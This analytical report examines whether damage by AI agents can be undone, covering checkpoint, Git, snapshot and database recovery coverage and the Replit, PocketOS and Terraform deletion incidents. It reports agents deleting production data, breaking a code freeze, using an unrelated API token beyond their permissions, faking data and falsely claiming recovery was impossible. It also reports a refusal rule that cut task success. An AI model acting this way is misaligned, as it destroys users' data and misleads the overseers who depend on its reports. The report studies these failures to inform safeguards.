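The most informative comparison is between retrying with and without undo. Without undo, each attempt starts from the mess the last one left, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt did. With undo, it solved seven more. This gives the recovery argument some support apart from safety, since an agent that can return to a known state is better at its job. But 13 problems is a small sample, and a newer model might succeed more often on the first attempt and gain less from undo.

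On the second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50.0%), compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. The researchers found that in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing components, because the artificial faults did not survive a restart. They warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as bad settings or broken hardware, so the AIOpsLab result is more convincing. In both benchmarks, the success rate counts repaired faults and doesn't measure whether each undo restored the earlier state exactly.

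### How rare are irreversible actions?

The confinement premise would matter less if agents hardly ever did anything irreversible. Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible seems to support this. It is a share of calls, however, and a company usually wants to know about whole sessions. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a session of n calls would be:

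1 − 0.992ⁿ

The chance of at least one irreversible action is about 33% in a session of 50 calls and about 55% in a session of 100. Irreversible actions can therefore be common in long sessions even if the rate per call is small.

Calls are not independent, though. An agent that answers customers may send an email in almost every session, while one that tidies up code may never send any. In 1,000 sessions of 50 calls each, a rate of 0.8% means that 400 of the 50,000 calls are irreversible. If each falls in a different session, 40% of sessions contain one. If they all come from eight sessions in which the agent only sent emails, 0.8% do. Both patterns fit the published figure, and Anthropic can't tell which is closer to the truth because it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

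The average also mixes different kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls. If, for illustration, 0.1% of software calls and 1.5% of other calls were irreversible, the overall rate would still be about 0.8%. But over 50 independent calls, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 5% for a coding agent and 53% for an agent doing other work. A company that plans to use an agent for customer service should not rely on an average based so heavily on software engineering.

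The figure comes from Claude's classifications, not from attempts to reverse the actions. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data behind those classifications, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Because so few calls were labelled irreversible, small errors could change the figure substantially. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls irreversible, about 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 calls with that label would be mistakes. If 1% of the calls it labelled reversible were deletions with no backup, the true rate of irreversible calls would be about 1.8%. Some of the actions may not have been real, because Anthropic can't distinguish live use from tests and doesn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

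The sample also includes tool calls that only look something up, so the irreversible share must be higher among calls that change something. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, 57% of the tools that have effects are irreversible, but that is a share of the tools agents could use, not of the calls they made.

A company that uses the 0.8% figure to justify less supervision also can't assume that the rate will stay the same once it removes the people overseeing its agents. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, though it regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Those people may have stopped some irreversible actions or told the agent not to attempt them. An attacker who controls an agent would choose its actions and would have no reason to keep to the average.

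### Requiring approval for what cannot be undone

One response is to let the agent act alone only when it can reverse the action, and otherwise have it ask a person. Government guidance has moved partly in this direction. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). That guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

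The deciding factor is therefore what is at stake, which overlaps with reversibility but is distinct from it. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a passage that calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", with system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records as examples. All three are hard to undo. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, is broader and refers to oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions". A test based on the seriousness of an error would catch a large refundable charge but not a misspelt announcement, while one based on reversibility might do the opposite.

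The agencies list reversibility as an additional control after a task has finished, alongside live monitoring and mandatory approval. They advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature, even if this slows work. In the recovery argument, by contrast, reversibility is a reason to require approval for fewer actions and work faster.

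"Rollback" in official guidance can also mean something narrower than repairing damage. The joint guidance recommends it to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which replaces a faulty version of the agent but doesn't bring back the records it deleted. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, calls more broadly for kill switches and rollback to stop an agent quickly, contain harm and restore the last known safe state. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, and that individuals use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

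Stopping every action that lacks a good undo can also keep agents from completing their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested such a rule with POLAR, which refuses a change if its reversibility score is below 0.8. They ran six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on the retail tasks. These scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, so they don't show how much harm the rule prevents. Asking a person about the blocked actions instead of refusing them could let agents complete some of the tasks they would otherwise fail, but only if that person reads the requests.

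## What snapshots, version control, soft deletion and transactions restore

The argument that damage can be undone depends on the company having already saved everything its agent can change. No single mechanism does this. Each one copies only certain things at certain times, and even together they can easily miss a change.

Suppose the online shop asks its agent to tidy up the label program on a developer's laptop. In one afternoon the agent makes five changes:

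- It edits the program file, which Git tracks.
- It runs a shell command that deletes a settings file. The developer had told Git to ignore this file because it contains passwords and keys.
- It runs a migration that deletes the old postcode column from the live database.
- It replaces the key that the shop uses to log in to its courier's service, and the courier cancels the old key.
- It uses the new key to book a collection for the next morning.

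The developer then decides that the whole job was a mistake and wants everything back as it was at noon.

### Session checkpoints in coding agents

Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. A rewind can therefore restore the label program, which the agent edited with one of these tools, but not the settings file, which it deleted from the shell.

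However, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), once Claude has edited a file with those tools, the checkpoints also cover later shell changes to the same file. This makes sense if a rewind writes back the whole file, whatever changed it last. If the agent had corrected a typo in the settings file with its editing tool before deleting the file, a rewind should have restored it. Whether a rewind undoes a shell deletion can therefore depend on what the agent did earlier in the session.

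Anthropic lists other gaps. A rewind usually leaves in place any edits made by subagents, which are helpers with their own sessions that take on part of the main agent's job. It also skips symbolic and hard links, which are file names that lead to data stored or shared elsewhere, and Claude Code shows a warning with the number of files skipped. If Claude Code has recorded no file edits since the chosen checkpoint, the menu has no option to restore code. A developer whose agent changed files only through the shell would therefore see that the changes couldn't be restored. But if the agent had also used its file-editing tools, the developer could restore only those edits and think everything had been restored.

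It is less clear whether checkpoints in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, cover changes made by shell commands. Cursor writes that its agent creates checkpoints before significant changes, "capturing the state of all modified files", and that a restore reverts files but not the conversation. It does not specify whether modified files include those changed by shell commands. Two reports on the company's user forum give reason for doubt. *Agent edits made via the terminal (script/shell writes) don't appear* describes edits by a Python script that were missing from Cursor's review panel, although Git showed them. In the older *Lost dozens of files*, an agent moved a project's code with a command, and restoring a checkpoint deleted the moved files without putting them back where they had been. The first report concerns the review panel, not checkpoints, and Cursor may since have fixed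 the fault in the second. A company can check its own version by having the agent delete a test file from the shell and then restoring a checkpoint.

Some other coding agents do record the effects of commands. Several use a shadow Git repository, which *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes as a separate repository that stores versions of the agent's workspace without altering the project's own Git history. Cline commits the current files to its shadow repository after each tool use, including commands. According to Cline, this captures files Git doesn't track. Docker's agent also has a shadow repository, but it covers less. According to Docker's *Snapshots*, it copies the project's ignore rules, so it would leave out the shop's settings file. It also leaves out new files larger than 2 MiB and everything outside the agent's working directory.

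*Safe to Resume?* reports that Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can save the workspace before terminal commands it recognises as destructive. But a command can destroy data without looking destructive. In *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026), a Cursor user describes an agent that wrote a test for an application and pointed it at the folder with the user's real data. The testing software empties its data folder before it starts, so the only visible command, which ran the test, erased the user's chat logs, characters and private keys.

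Git had no copy because the user had set it to ignore the folder. The deletion bypassed the Windows Recycle Bin, and Windows' earliest saved copy of the disk was made five hours after the loss. Only one character survived, because the user had published it on GitHub and backed up its memory files outside the project folder. This is one user's unverified account, though it includes the code and a timeline. The user had also turned off Cursor's automatic review of commands, but doubts that the review would have stopped a routine test.

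A more reliable approach is to record changes in the filesystem, the layer of the operating system through which programs read and write files. This captures changes whether they come from an editing tool, a command or a test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests one such system, YoloFS. After each command, the agent sees a summary of the files it created, deleted or modified, and can return to an earlier snapshot. The changes become final only when the user commits them.

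The researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, none of the agents they tested reliably prevented the damage. With it, Claude noticed in one task that an optimisation program had deleted a documentation file and overwritten source code, and rolled back the changes. In another case, an agent read two altered settings files and accepted them as expected fixes. The user could still reject that change because YoloFS had not yet applied it. Filesystem snapshots therefore fix the coverage problem for files, but the agent or the user still has to recognise the damage.

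Restoring files also doesn't change programs that are already running. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a sandbox's state includes both its files and the memory of its processes, and that rolling back only one makes them inconsistent. If the label program was running when the developer rewound the session, it might keep using the agent's version until someone restarted it.

### Checkpoints in platforms that host or run agents

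Replit hosts both its agent and the applications the agent builds, so its checkpoints can include a database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as "a complete snapshot" of the application's state, covering files, conversation, settings and database contents. But each application has separate development and production databases, and the production database holds the live data. According to Replit's data recovery guide, a rollback returns the development database to its earlier state and leaves the production database unchanged. The guide says a rollback includes the development database by default, but *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says the user must select it.

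This boundary matters even though Replit doesn't allow its agent to modify the production database. When the user publishes the application, Replit updates the production database with the structural changes the agent made in development. If the shop used Replit, its agent could delete the postcode column in development, and publishing would then delete it from production. A checkpoint rollback would restore only the development copy. Publishing again might recreate the column in production, but it would be empty.

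Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, restores less. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a rewind restores a session's own stored values and files, but not values shared across a user's sessions or across the whole application. The rewind adds an entry to the session's log and keeps the undone requests there for auditing, but hides them from the model. Google leaves developers to restore any outside system that a tool has changed, and warns against rewinding an active session because the software does not update values, files and log in a single transaction. The rewind would not undo any of the shop's five changes, because none of them belongs to the session's own state.

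### Git

Git stores a version of a file only when a developer stages it, which selects its current contents for the next commit, and then commits it. Git has no copy of untracked files, which nobody has added, or of ignored files, which the project's rules exclude. The shop can recover the label program from the last commit, but not the settings file. Developers often set Git to ignore the files that are hardest to recreate, such as those with keys or users' data.

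Git also has no copy of edits that the developer hasn't staged or committed, and an agent can destroy them with Git's recovery command. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user reports that an agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file. The command replaced the file with Git's older version and erased several new entries, which the user could not find in either Git's or Cursor's history.

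Restoring Git's own state can also be incomplete. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published experiments on six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database engine. They ran the tools in 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the test text, for 32 observations in total. A complete repeat produced the same results. For Git, they compared the latest commit on the branch, the staged contents, the files on disk and the records of any unfinished merge. They did not compare Git's internal history of branch movements or its timestamps, so "restored" here covers only the four items they compared.

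The documented way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files and staged contents alone. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything that was measured. It failed when the commit had completed a merge of two branches. While a merge is pending, Git keeps small files that identify the other branch's commit and hold the planned message. Committing removes them, and the soft reset did not bring them back in either observation. The project's files looked right, but Git no longer had a record that a merge was in progress. A developer who then committed would record the combined text as an ordinary change, with no link to the other branch.

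Another tool unstages files. If the whole file had been staged, staging it again restores the earlier state. But if the developer had staged one version and then edited the file further, staging it again replaces the staged version with the newer one, which is still on disk. An agent that unstages and restages files could therefore cause the developer to commit unfinished work.

### Snapshots of a disk

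A disk snapshot covers everything on the disk, whichever program wrote it. Railway, a hosting company, stores each customer's PostgreSQL database on a volume, a virtual disk attached to the service. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, the company's snapshots are copy-on-write, meaning the snapshot and the live volume share any data that hasn't changed. When a customer chooses a snapshot to restore, Railway prepares a new volume from it and detaches the old one without deleting it. The customer then reviews and deploys the change, and the service restarts on the restored data.

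For the shop, a nightly snapshot of the database's volume would restore the postcode column as it was the previous night. A snapshot of the laptop's disk would restore the label program and the ignored settings file. Neither snapshot would cover the other machine. Even an exactly restored file may not work with systems that have changed since the snapshot. The settings file would contain a key that the courier has since cancelled, so the label program couldn't log in until the developer entered the new one.

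A copy also contains only what existed when the software made it. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, when a web page had saved a draft only after the first edit, reopening its address restored only that edit in all three browsers. Recovery also depended on the browser profile, the folder in which a browser keeps a user's data. In Chromium and Firefox, a page that saved every change recovered the full draft after a restart with the same profile, but not with a different one. A company that runs its agent in a new profile for each task would lose such drafts even if the page saved every change.

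### Recovery from a database's log

A database's log can be used to restore states between two snapshots. PostgreSQL writes each change to this log before it updates the tables, so that it can recover from a crash. Point-in-time recovery archives the log as well as full copies of the database. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, Railway restores a database by creating a new database service, loading the latest copy made before the chosen moment, and replaying the archived log up to that moment.

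If the migration ran at 16:00, the shop could choose 15:59 and get a database with the old column and every order up to that minute. Railway leaves the original service running, so the developer can copy the postcodes back into it and keep the orders placed since. Replit instead replaces the live production data with the restored version, and notes that this affects the whole database. Neither method undoes one bad command and leaves the rest in place, so a person has to work out which data to carry over.

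The log covers only one database and only the period since someone switched archiving on. Railway warns that a customer who enables it today can't restore to yesterday. If the archive for a PostgreSQL database later stays unreachable until 5 GiB of log files are waiting, Railway discards log files so that the database can keep running. This leaves a gap in the log and shortens the period to which the customer can restore.

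For MySQL, another database engine, Railway made the opposite choice and keeps each log file on the database's volume until the upload succeeds, even if the volume has to grow. If the archive lacks a file that a restore needs, the restored service won't start, which is better than starting with missing rows. The most recent point to which a MySQL database can be restored is about a minute ago.

Railway also gives the restored service a login that can read and write to the archive, so anyone who can see that service's settings could alter the backups. If the shop lets an agent inspect the restored database's configuration, it may also give the agent access to those backups.

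### Transactions before and after commit

Aborting a migration can restore the postcode column only if the database engine supports running migrations inside a transaction. PostgreSQL does, but MySQL commits most structural changes automatically, so the agent would have no open transaction to abort.

An agent may not control when a commit happens. One tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested changes rows in a SQLite database and commits before it returns its result to the agent. When they sent `ROLLBACK` afterwards, no transaction was open, so it restored nothing. An agent that planned to change a row, check the outcome and roll back if it looked wrong therefore could not undo the change that way, even though SQLite supports transactions. The tool did not save the old values, but when the software around the agent had saved them beforehand, a new update restored them.

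They also tested a tool that creates tables, and undid its action by deleting the new table. For a plain table, this restored the database's earlier structure and rows. But if the table used SQLite's `AUTOINCREMENT` option, which gives each new row a number never used before, SQLite also created an internal table called `sqlite_sequence` to store the last number used. Deleting the new table left this internal table behind, though empty. The leftover table will seldom cause problems, but it is one reason Waghmare and Sufi class creating a table as compensable rather than restorable.

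Two of the 16 scenarios only read data, and in six others someone else changed the data before the undo. Of the remaining eight, the undo restored the measured state exactly in four and failed to in the other four: the merge, the partly staged file, the numbered table and the late `ROLLBACK`. Waghmare and Sufi picked the scenarios to test particular recovery claims and used small, artificial files and databases, so these counts don't measure how often undo fails in general. They do show that a documented undo can miss part of the state even on one machine, with no outside party involved.

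### Soft deletion

Soft deletion usually covers only deletions made through the software that provides it. The shop's customer database might hide a deleted customer's record by adding a deletion date, and staff can clear the date to restore it. A command sent directly to the database can erase the same record without setting a date. The Windows Recycle Bin has the same weakness, as the Cursor user found when a test deleted the data folder.

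Soft deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces every customer's postcode with the same wrong one, it has deleted no records, so the recycle bin is empty. For keys, though, soft deletion can be the only remedy. Some services let a customer disable an old key before deleting it permanently. If the courier offered this, the shop could re-enable the old key, and the restored settings file would work.

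### What the shop can get back

The table compares how the mechanisms handle the shop's five changes, assuming that the agent edited the program with a file-editing tool, that the settings file had not been changed earlier in the session, and that the database is on a separate server.

| Mechanism | Edited program file | Deleted settings file | Deleted database column | Replaced key | Courier booking |
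|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoint | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Git | Yes, as last committed | No | No | No | No |
| Snapshot of the laptop's disk | Yes, as of the snapshot | Yes, with the cancelled key | No | No | No |
| Snapshot of the database's volume | No | No | Yes, as of the snapshot | No | No |
| Point-in-time recovery | No | No | Yes, as of just before the migration | No | No |
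| Soft deletion | No | Only if the command uses the recycle bin | No | Only if the courier keeps old keys | No |
| Open transaction | No | No | Yes, if the engine allows it | No | No |
| Committed transaction | No | No | No | No | No |

A disk snapshot of the laptop and point-in-time recovery for the database would together restore three of the five changes. The developer would have to match the two restores, since an old program needs the database structure it was written for. Replit tells its users to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and then publish again.

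The courier booking remains. *ACRFence* (2026) treats this as a case of the output commit problem, long known to designers of crash-recovery systems, in which returning a system to an earlier state doesn't take back what it has already sent out. The shop can only try compensation, by asking the courier to cancel the collection.

The table also shows how a company can satisfy the coverage premise for a narrower job. If the agent could only edit files in one folder, and the filesystem took a snapshot of that folder after every command, snapshots would cover all its changes. Giving the agent the database login would require a second mechanism, and giving it the courier key would make full coverage impossible. The company therefore needs to check coverage each time it adds a permission.

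### Deleting a volume and deleting inside a database

A provider's safeguard may cover one way of losing data and not another, even when the customer loses the same records. After April 2026, a Railway customer called docrocket-mad, whose business taught science to children in Atlantic Canada, asked for help on the company's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone had accidentally run a command that deleted the live database's main schema (the named container for its tables) and everything in it, including booking, customer and financial records. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent with a database login could run the same command.

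The customer asked for help about 20 minutes after the deletion. Railway's dashboard showed no backups, and the first reply was that the company could do nothing without them. The customer then pointed to Railway's blog post about PocketOS, a company whose volume an AI agent had deleted. According to the customer's account of the post, Railway had recovered that data from "disaster backups", which it keeps even when the user has not set up any.

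The reply that the forum later marked as the solution rejected the comparison. PocketOS's agent had called Railway's own interface to delete a volume, and Railway keeps snapshots of deleted volumes. In the new case, the volume was intact and the database was running normally. The business had lost its records because the database carried out a valid command from a user, and Railway can't reverse individual commands unless the customer has arranged backups.

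The distinction explains which safeguard applied, but not whether the data still existed somewhere. A copy of the volume made before the deletion would have contained the tables, regardless of how they were later removed. Nobody in the thread said whether Railway had such a copy. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the records from the log in that copy. They then accepted the explanation and closed the thread without reporting whether the data was recovered.

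Railway recommends scheduled volume snapshots for recovering from data mistakes, and point-in-time recovery for returning to the moment before someone deletes a table. Either could have restored the schema if the customer had enabled it beforehand. The protection that Railway applied to deleted volumes didn't help, though the customer had reasonably taken it for a general backup. The customer also asked Railway to state more clearly that its backup feature doesn't protect against deletions inside a database, but that wording would be too broad.

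## Replit, PocketOS and other deletions: what came back and how

Several people have found out in public whether an agent could destroy their backups along with the original data. In the best-documented cases, the data came back, but in two of them it came from a copy the customer could neither see nor restore.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an application on Replit by describing what he wanted to its agent. He posted about it almost daily, so the order of events is fairly clear, although press reports number the days differently.

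According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he wrote on 12 July that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He then complained that the agent had spent a day covering up faults with fake data and reports, and had lied about a test. The Register dates this complaint to 18 July, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives 17 July.

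On Friday 18 July, Lemkin announced in a post reproduced by The Stack (2025) that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, because Replit had no setting that could enforce it. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent as saying that the damage covered the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

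The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore databases. On 19 July he posted that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he started the rollback himself. A Replit spokesperson, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), also credited the checkpoints. Judging by the posts, the data was missing for about a day.

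On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to give each application separate development and production databases. Replit also improved its restore feature, gave the agent access to the company's documentation, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The same day, Lemkin tried another code freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his first instruction.

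### Fabricated records and the single database

The dated posts don't support the claim, made in some accounts, that the agent invented data to hide the deletion. Lemkin complained about fake data before he announced the deletion. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, is one of the accounts that make this claim. In a later video, Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people, but The Register doesn't say when the agent created it. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but doesn't connect this to the invented records.

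In its guide from the time, quoted by The Stack, Replit promised that a rollback would reverse "any database changes" and affect the "entire development environment". This is also easy to misread as a promise about production databases, which the wording alone did not cover. But Lemkin's application used a single database for both development and live use, so rolling back the development environment also restored the live records.

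The shared database therefore both caused the accident and made it easy to reverse. Replit later separated the development and production databases, which makes the same accident much less likely but also means a checkpoint rollback no longer restores live data.

In the Replit case, the checkpoint survived the deletion, and the customer could restore it without help. This supports the premise that checkpoints survive an agent's deletions, but nobody has shown whether the agent could have deleted them if it had tried. Lemkin reported a successful recovery but did not publish a comparison of the restored records with the originals.

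Several records of the Replit deletion still don't reflect that the customer reversed it. The OECD entry, whose text is AI-generated, reports "permanent data loss". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a deletion "without warning or rollback". The AI Incident Database still has "Loss of Production Data" in its title, which was true only on the first day. Anyone who uses these records to count irreversible accidents will wrongly include this one.

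### What an agent's word about recovery is worth

Replit's rollback worked, although the agent had told Lemkin it would not. SaaStr writes that this false claim nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it and started re-entering his records by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work, because a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint.

Replit's spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" that a restore was impossible. Masad told users that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. To fix this, Replit had the agent search the documentation before answering. This should help with questions about what the product can do, but documentation can't show whether a particular checkpoint still exists or will load.

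Lemkin's agent was too pessimistic about recovery. An overly optimistic agent could do more harm, because a user told that a good backup exists has a reason to approve a deletion. In either case, the agent's claim can't replace a trial restore.

Agents' reports can still alert users to a loss. According to Tom's Hardware, when Claude deleted the Chicago law professor's syllabus and lecture notes, it left him a message naming the missing files, describing them as "not restored" and suggesting Dropbox. He found the message after lunch and got the files back. The message was accurate, but Dropbox had the copies regardless of what Claude wrote.

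### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post on X, which the hosting company ETC Maryland (2026) reproduced in full.

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing. It found that a login didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that PocketOS rented from Railway. This required an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

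The agent sent a single request to Railway's API that deleted the volume with the live database. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within the last three months had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

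On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, also says the customer has all its data back. As with Replit, a version of the story without the recovery still circulates. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) still treats the three months of records as permanently lost.

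It is not clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they still existed. He also mentions the "disaster backups" that Railway stores at another site, but he doesn't say that Railway used either for the recovery.

Whichever it was, only Railway's staff could restore it. The backups PocketOS relied on did not meet the survival premise, because a program with the right token could delete them along with the data. A copy outside the agent's reach did survive, but PocketOS didn't know about it, so the company could not have cited it beforehand as a reason to trust the agent. A safety case written on Thursday would have had to cite the backups in the volume, and the deletion would have disproved it by Friday evening.

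### How far the token reached

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that this token had the widest scope possible, but that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

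Both positions have some merit. A token limited to the staging environment should have confined the agent to staging. But such limits restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted to restrict what it could do. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that can change web addresses but not delete a disk. A program that manages a live site's addresses needs access to the live environment, so a token limited to that environment might still have allowed the program to delete the database.

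Crane also published the agent's explanation of its mistake, which he treats as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the known facts, but the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to a question, much as Replit's agent wrote a false account of what a rollback could do. Railway's record of the request is stronger evidence of what happened, though not of why the agent sent the request.

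### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API had none

If Crane had deleted the same volume himself in Railway's web dashboard, Railway would have scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed him a link to cancel it. Deletions through the API took effect at once.

The routes differed because they were meant for different users. People click the wrong button, so the dashboard asked for confirmation and delayed the result. The API served scripts that build and update software automatically. According to Abdelwahab, the developers who wrote those scripts relied on Railway to carry out a request once the program had proved its identity. A tested script sends the same request every time, so a delay seems unnecessary. Like a person, an agent can misjudge a situation in a new way each time, but it sends its requests through the API.

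Railway changed the API within days. All volume deletions are now soft deletions, which the customer can undo for 48 hours, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. An employee confirmed the 48-hour period in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026) records that in early May a customer who had deleted the wrong volume received an automated reply about a restoration link valid for 48 hours. It is unclear from the thread whether that deletion went through the API.

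This strengthens the survival premise, because an agent with a stolen token can no longer delete a volume immediately. But the protection depends on where the restoration link goes. If the agent also manages the mailbox that receives Railway's emails, it could archive the warning as routine. The restoration period is also short. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, but a small company that lost a volume on Friday afternoon and noticed on Monday morning would be too late to restore it.

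The change also applies only to deleted volumes, so it would not have helped the customer who dropped a schema inside a running database. Railway's *Backups* still warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and doesn't mention a delay before wiping. It also says that a backup can be restored only within the project and environment it came from. A customer who wants a copy elsewhere can turn on point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which, according to Railway, keeps about four weeks of history in a separate storage bucket. But an agent with a token that has power over the whole account might be able to delete that bucket too.

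Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and short-lived tokens. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but the connection can limit only agents that use it. PocketOS's agent could run commands on a developer's computer and had found a token there. As Abdelwahab notes, it skipped the existing safeguards by calling the API directly. The newer connection can't protect a company until such tokens are removed from places the agent can reach.

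### The same request eleven days earlier

On 13 April 2026, another Railway customer made the same API request as PocketOS's agent and got a different answer. In *Postgres volume lost*, a post on the company's forum, antjanlaban (2026) explained that a database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them, but deleted the one with the live data, then asked whether Railway had any copy from before 20:40 that evening. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

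A Railway employee replied that the request deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer did not answer, and Railway's software later marked the thread as solved. The thread contains no sign that anyone recovered the data.

At about the same time, a Railway customer lost around 5 GB when a redeployment overwrote a volume, again with no mention of an agent. In yestheboxer's thread, *Redeploying a timescale image caused my volume to be wiped!*, the same employee wrote that "We do not maintain infrastructure-level snapshots of volumes". This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. Those backups may not have covered these volumes, the employee may not have known about them, or Railway may have meant different things by "snapshot" and "backup".

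The two customers who deleted a volume through the API also attracted different amounts of attention. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes, and his post spread widely on X and the technology forum Hacker News. The earlier customer got a single public reply. Railway may have tried harder for PocketOS because of the publicity, or it may have had a technical reason, such as a copy that existed in only one case.

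Either way, a customer can't plan around copies that a provider uses at its own discretion. Crane argues that hosting companies should publish commitments on recovery, so that customers know in advance what they will get back and how soon. Without such a commitment, the shop in the earlier examples could not cite the provider's probable ability to restore its data as evidence in a safety case, because recovery would depend on what the provider's staff chose to do.

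### A Terraform deletion, February 2026

Provider staff also helped Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, recover from a deletion. He describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description, and it keeps a state file that lists everything it manages.

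Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Terraform therefore found no record of the existing systems and started to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to remove only the duplicates.

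Grigorev then copied the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets. Claude replaced the current file with the old one, which he didn't notice, and decided it would be simpler to remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`. This command deletes everything listed in the state file. By about 11 p.m. it had deleted the course platform's network, servers and database, along with two and a half years of students' work.

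AWS made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. Grigorev could see a log entry for the latest one but could not open it, and AWS support confirmed that the deletion request had removed the snapshots along with the database. Support then found a snapshot on its side that was not visible in his account. He had upgraded his support contract to get a faster answer, which raised his AWS bill by about 10%. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported that he recovered the data with AWS's help, but it quotes his own account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

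If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. that day, any work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing. Grigorev doesn't mention any missing work or say whether he checked for it.

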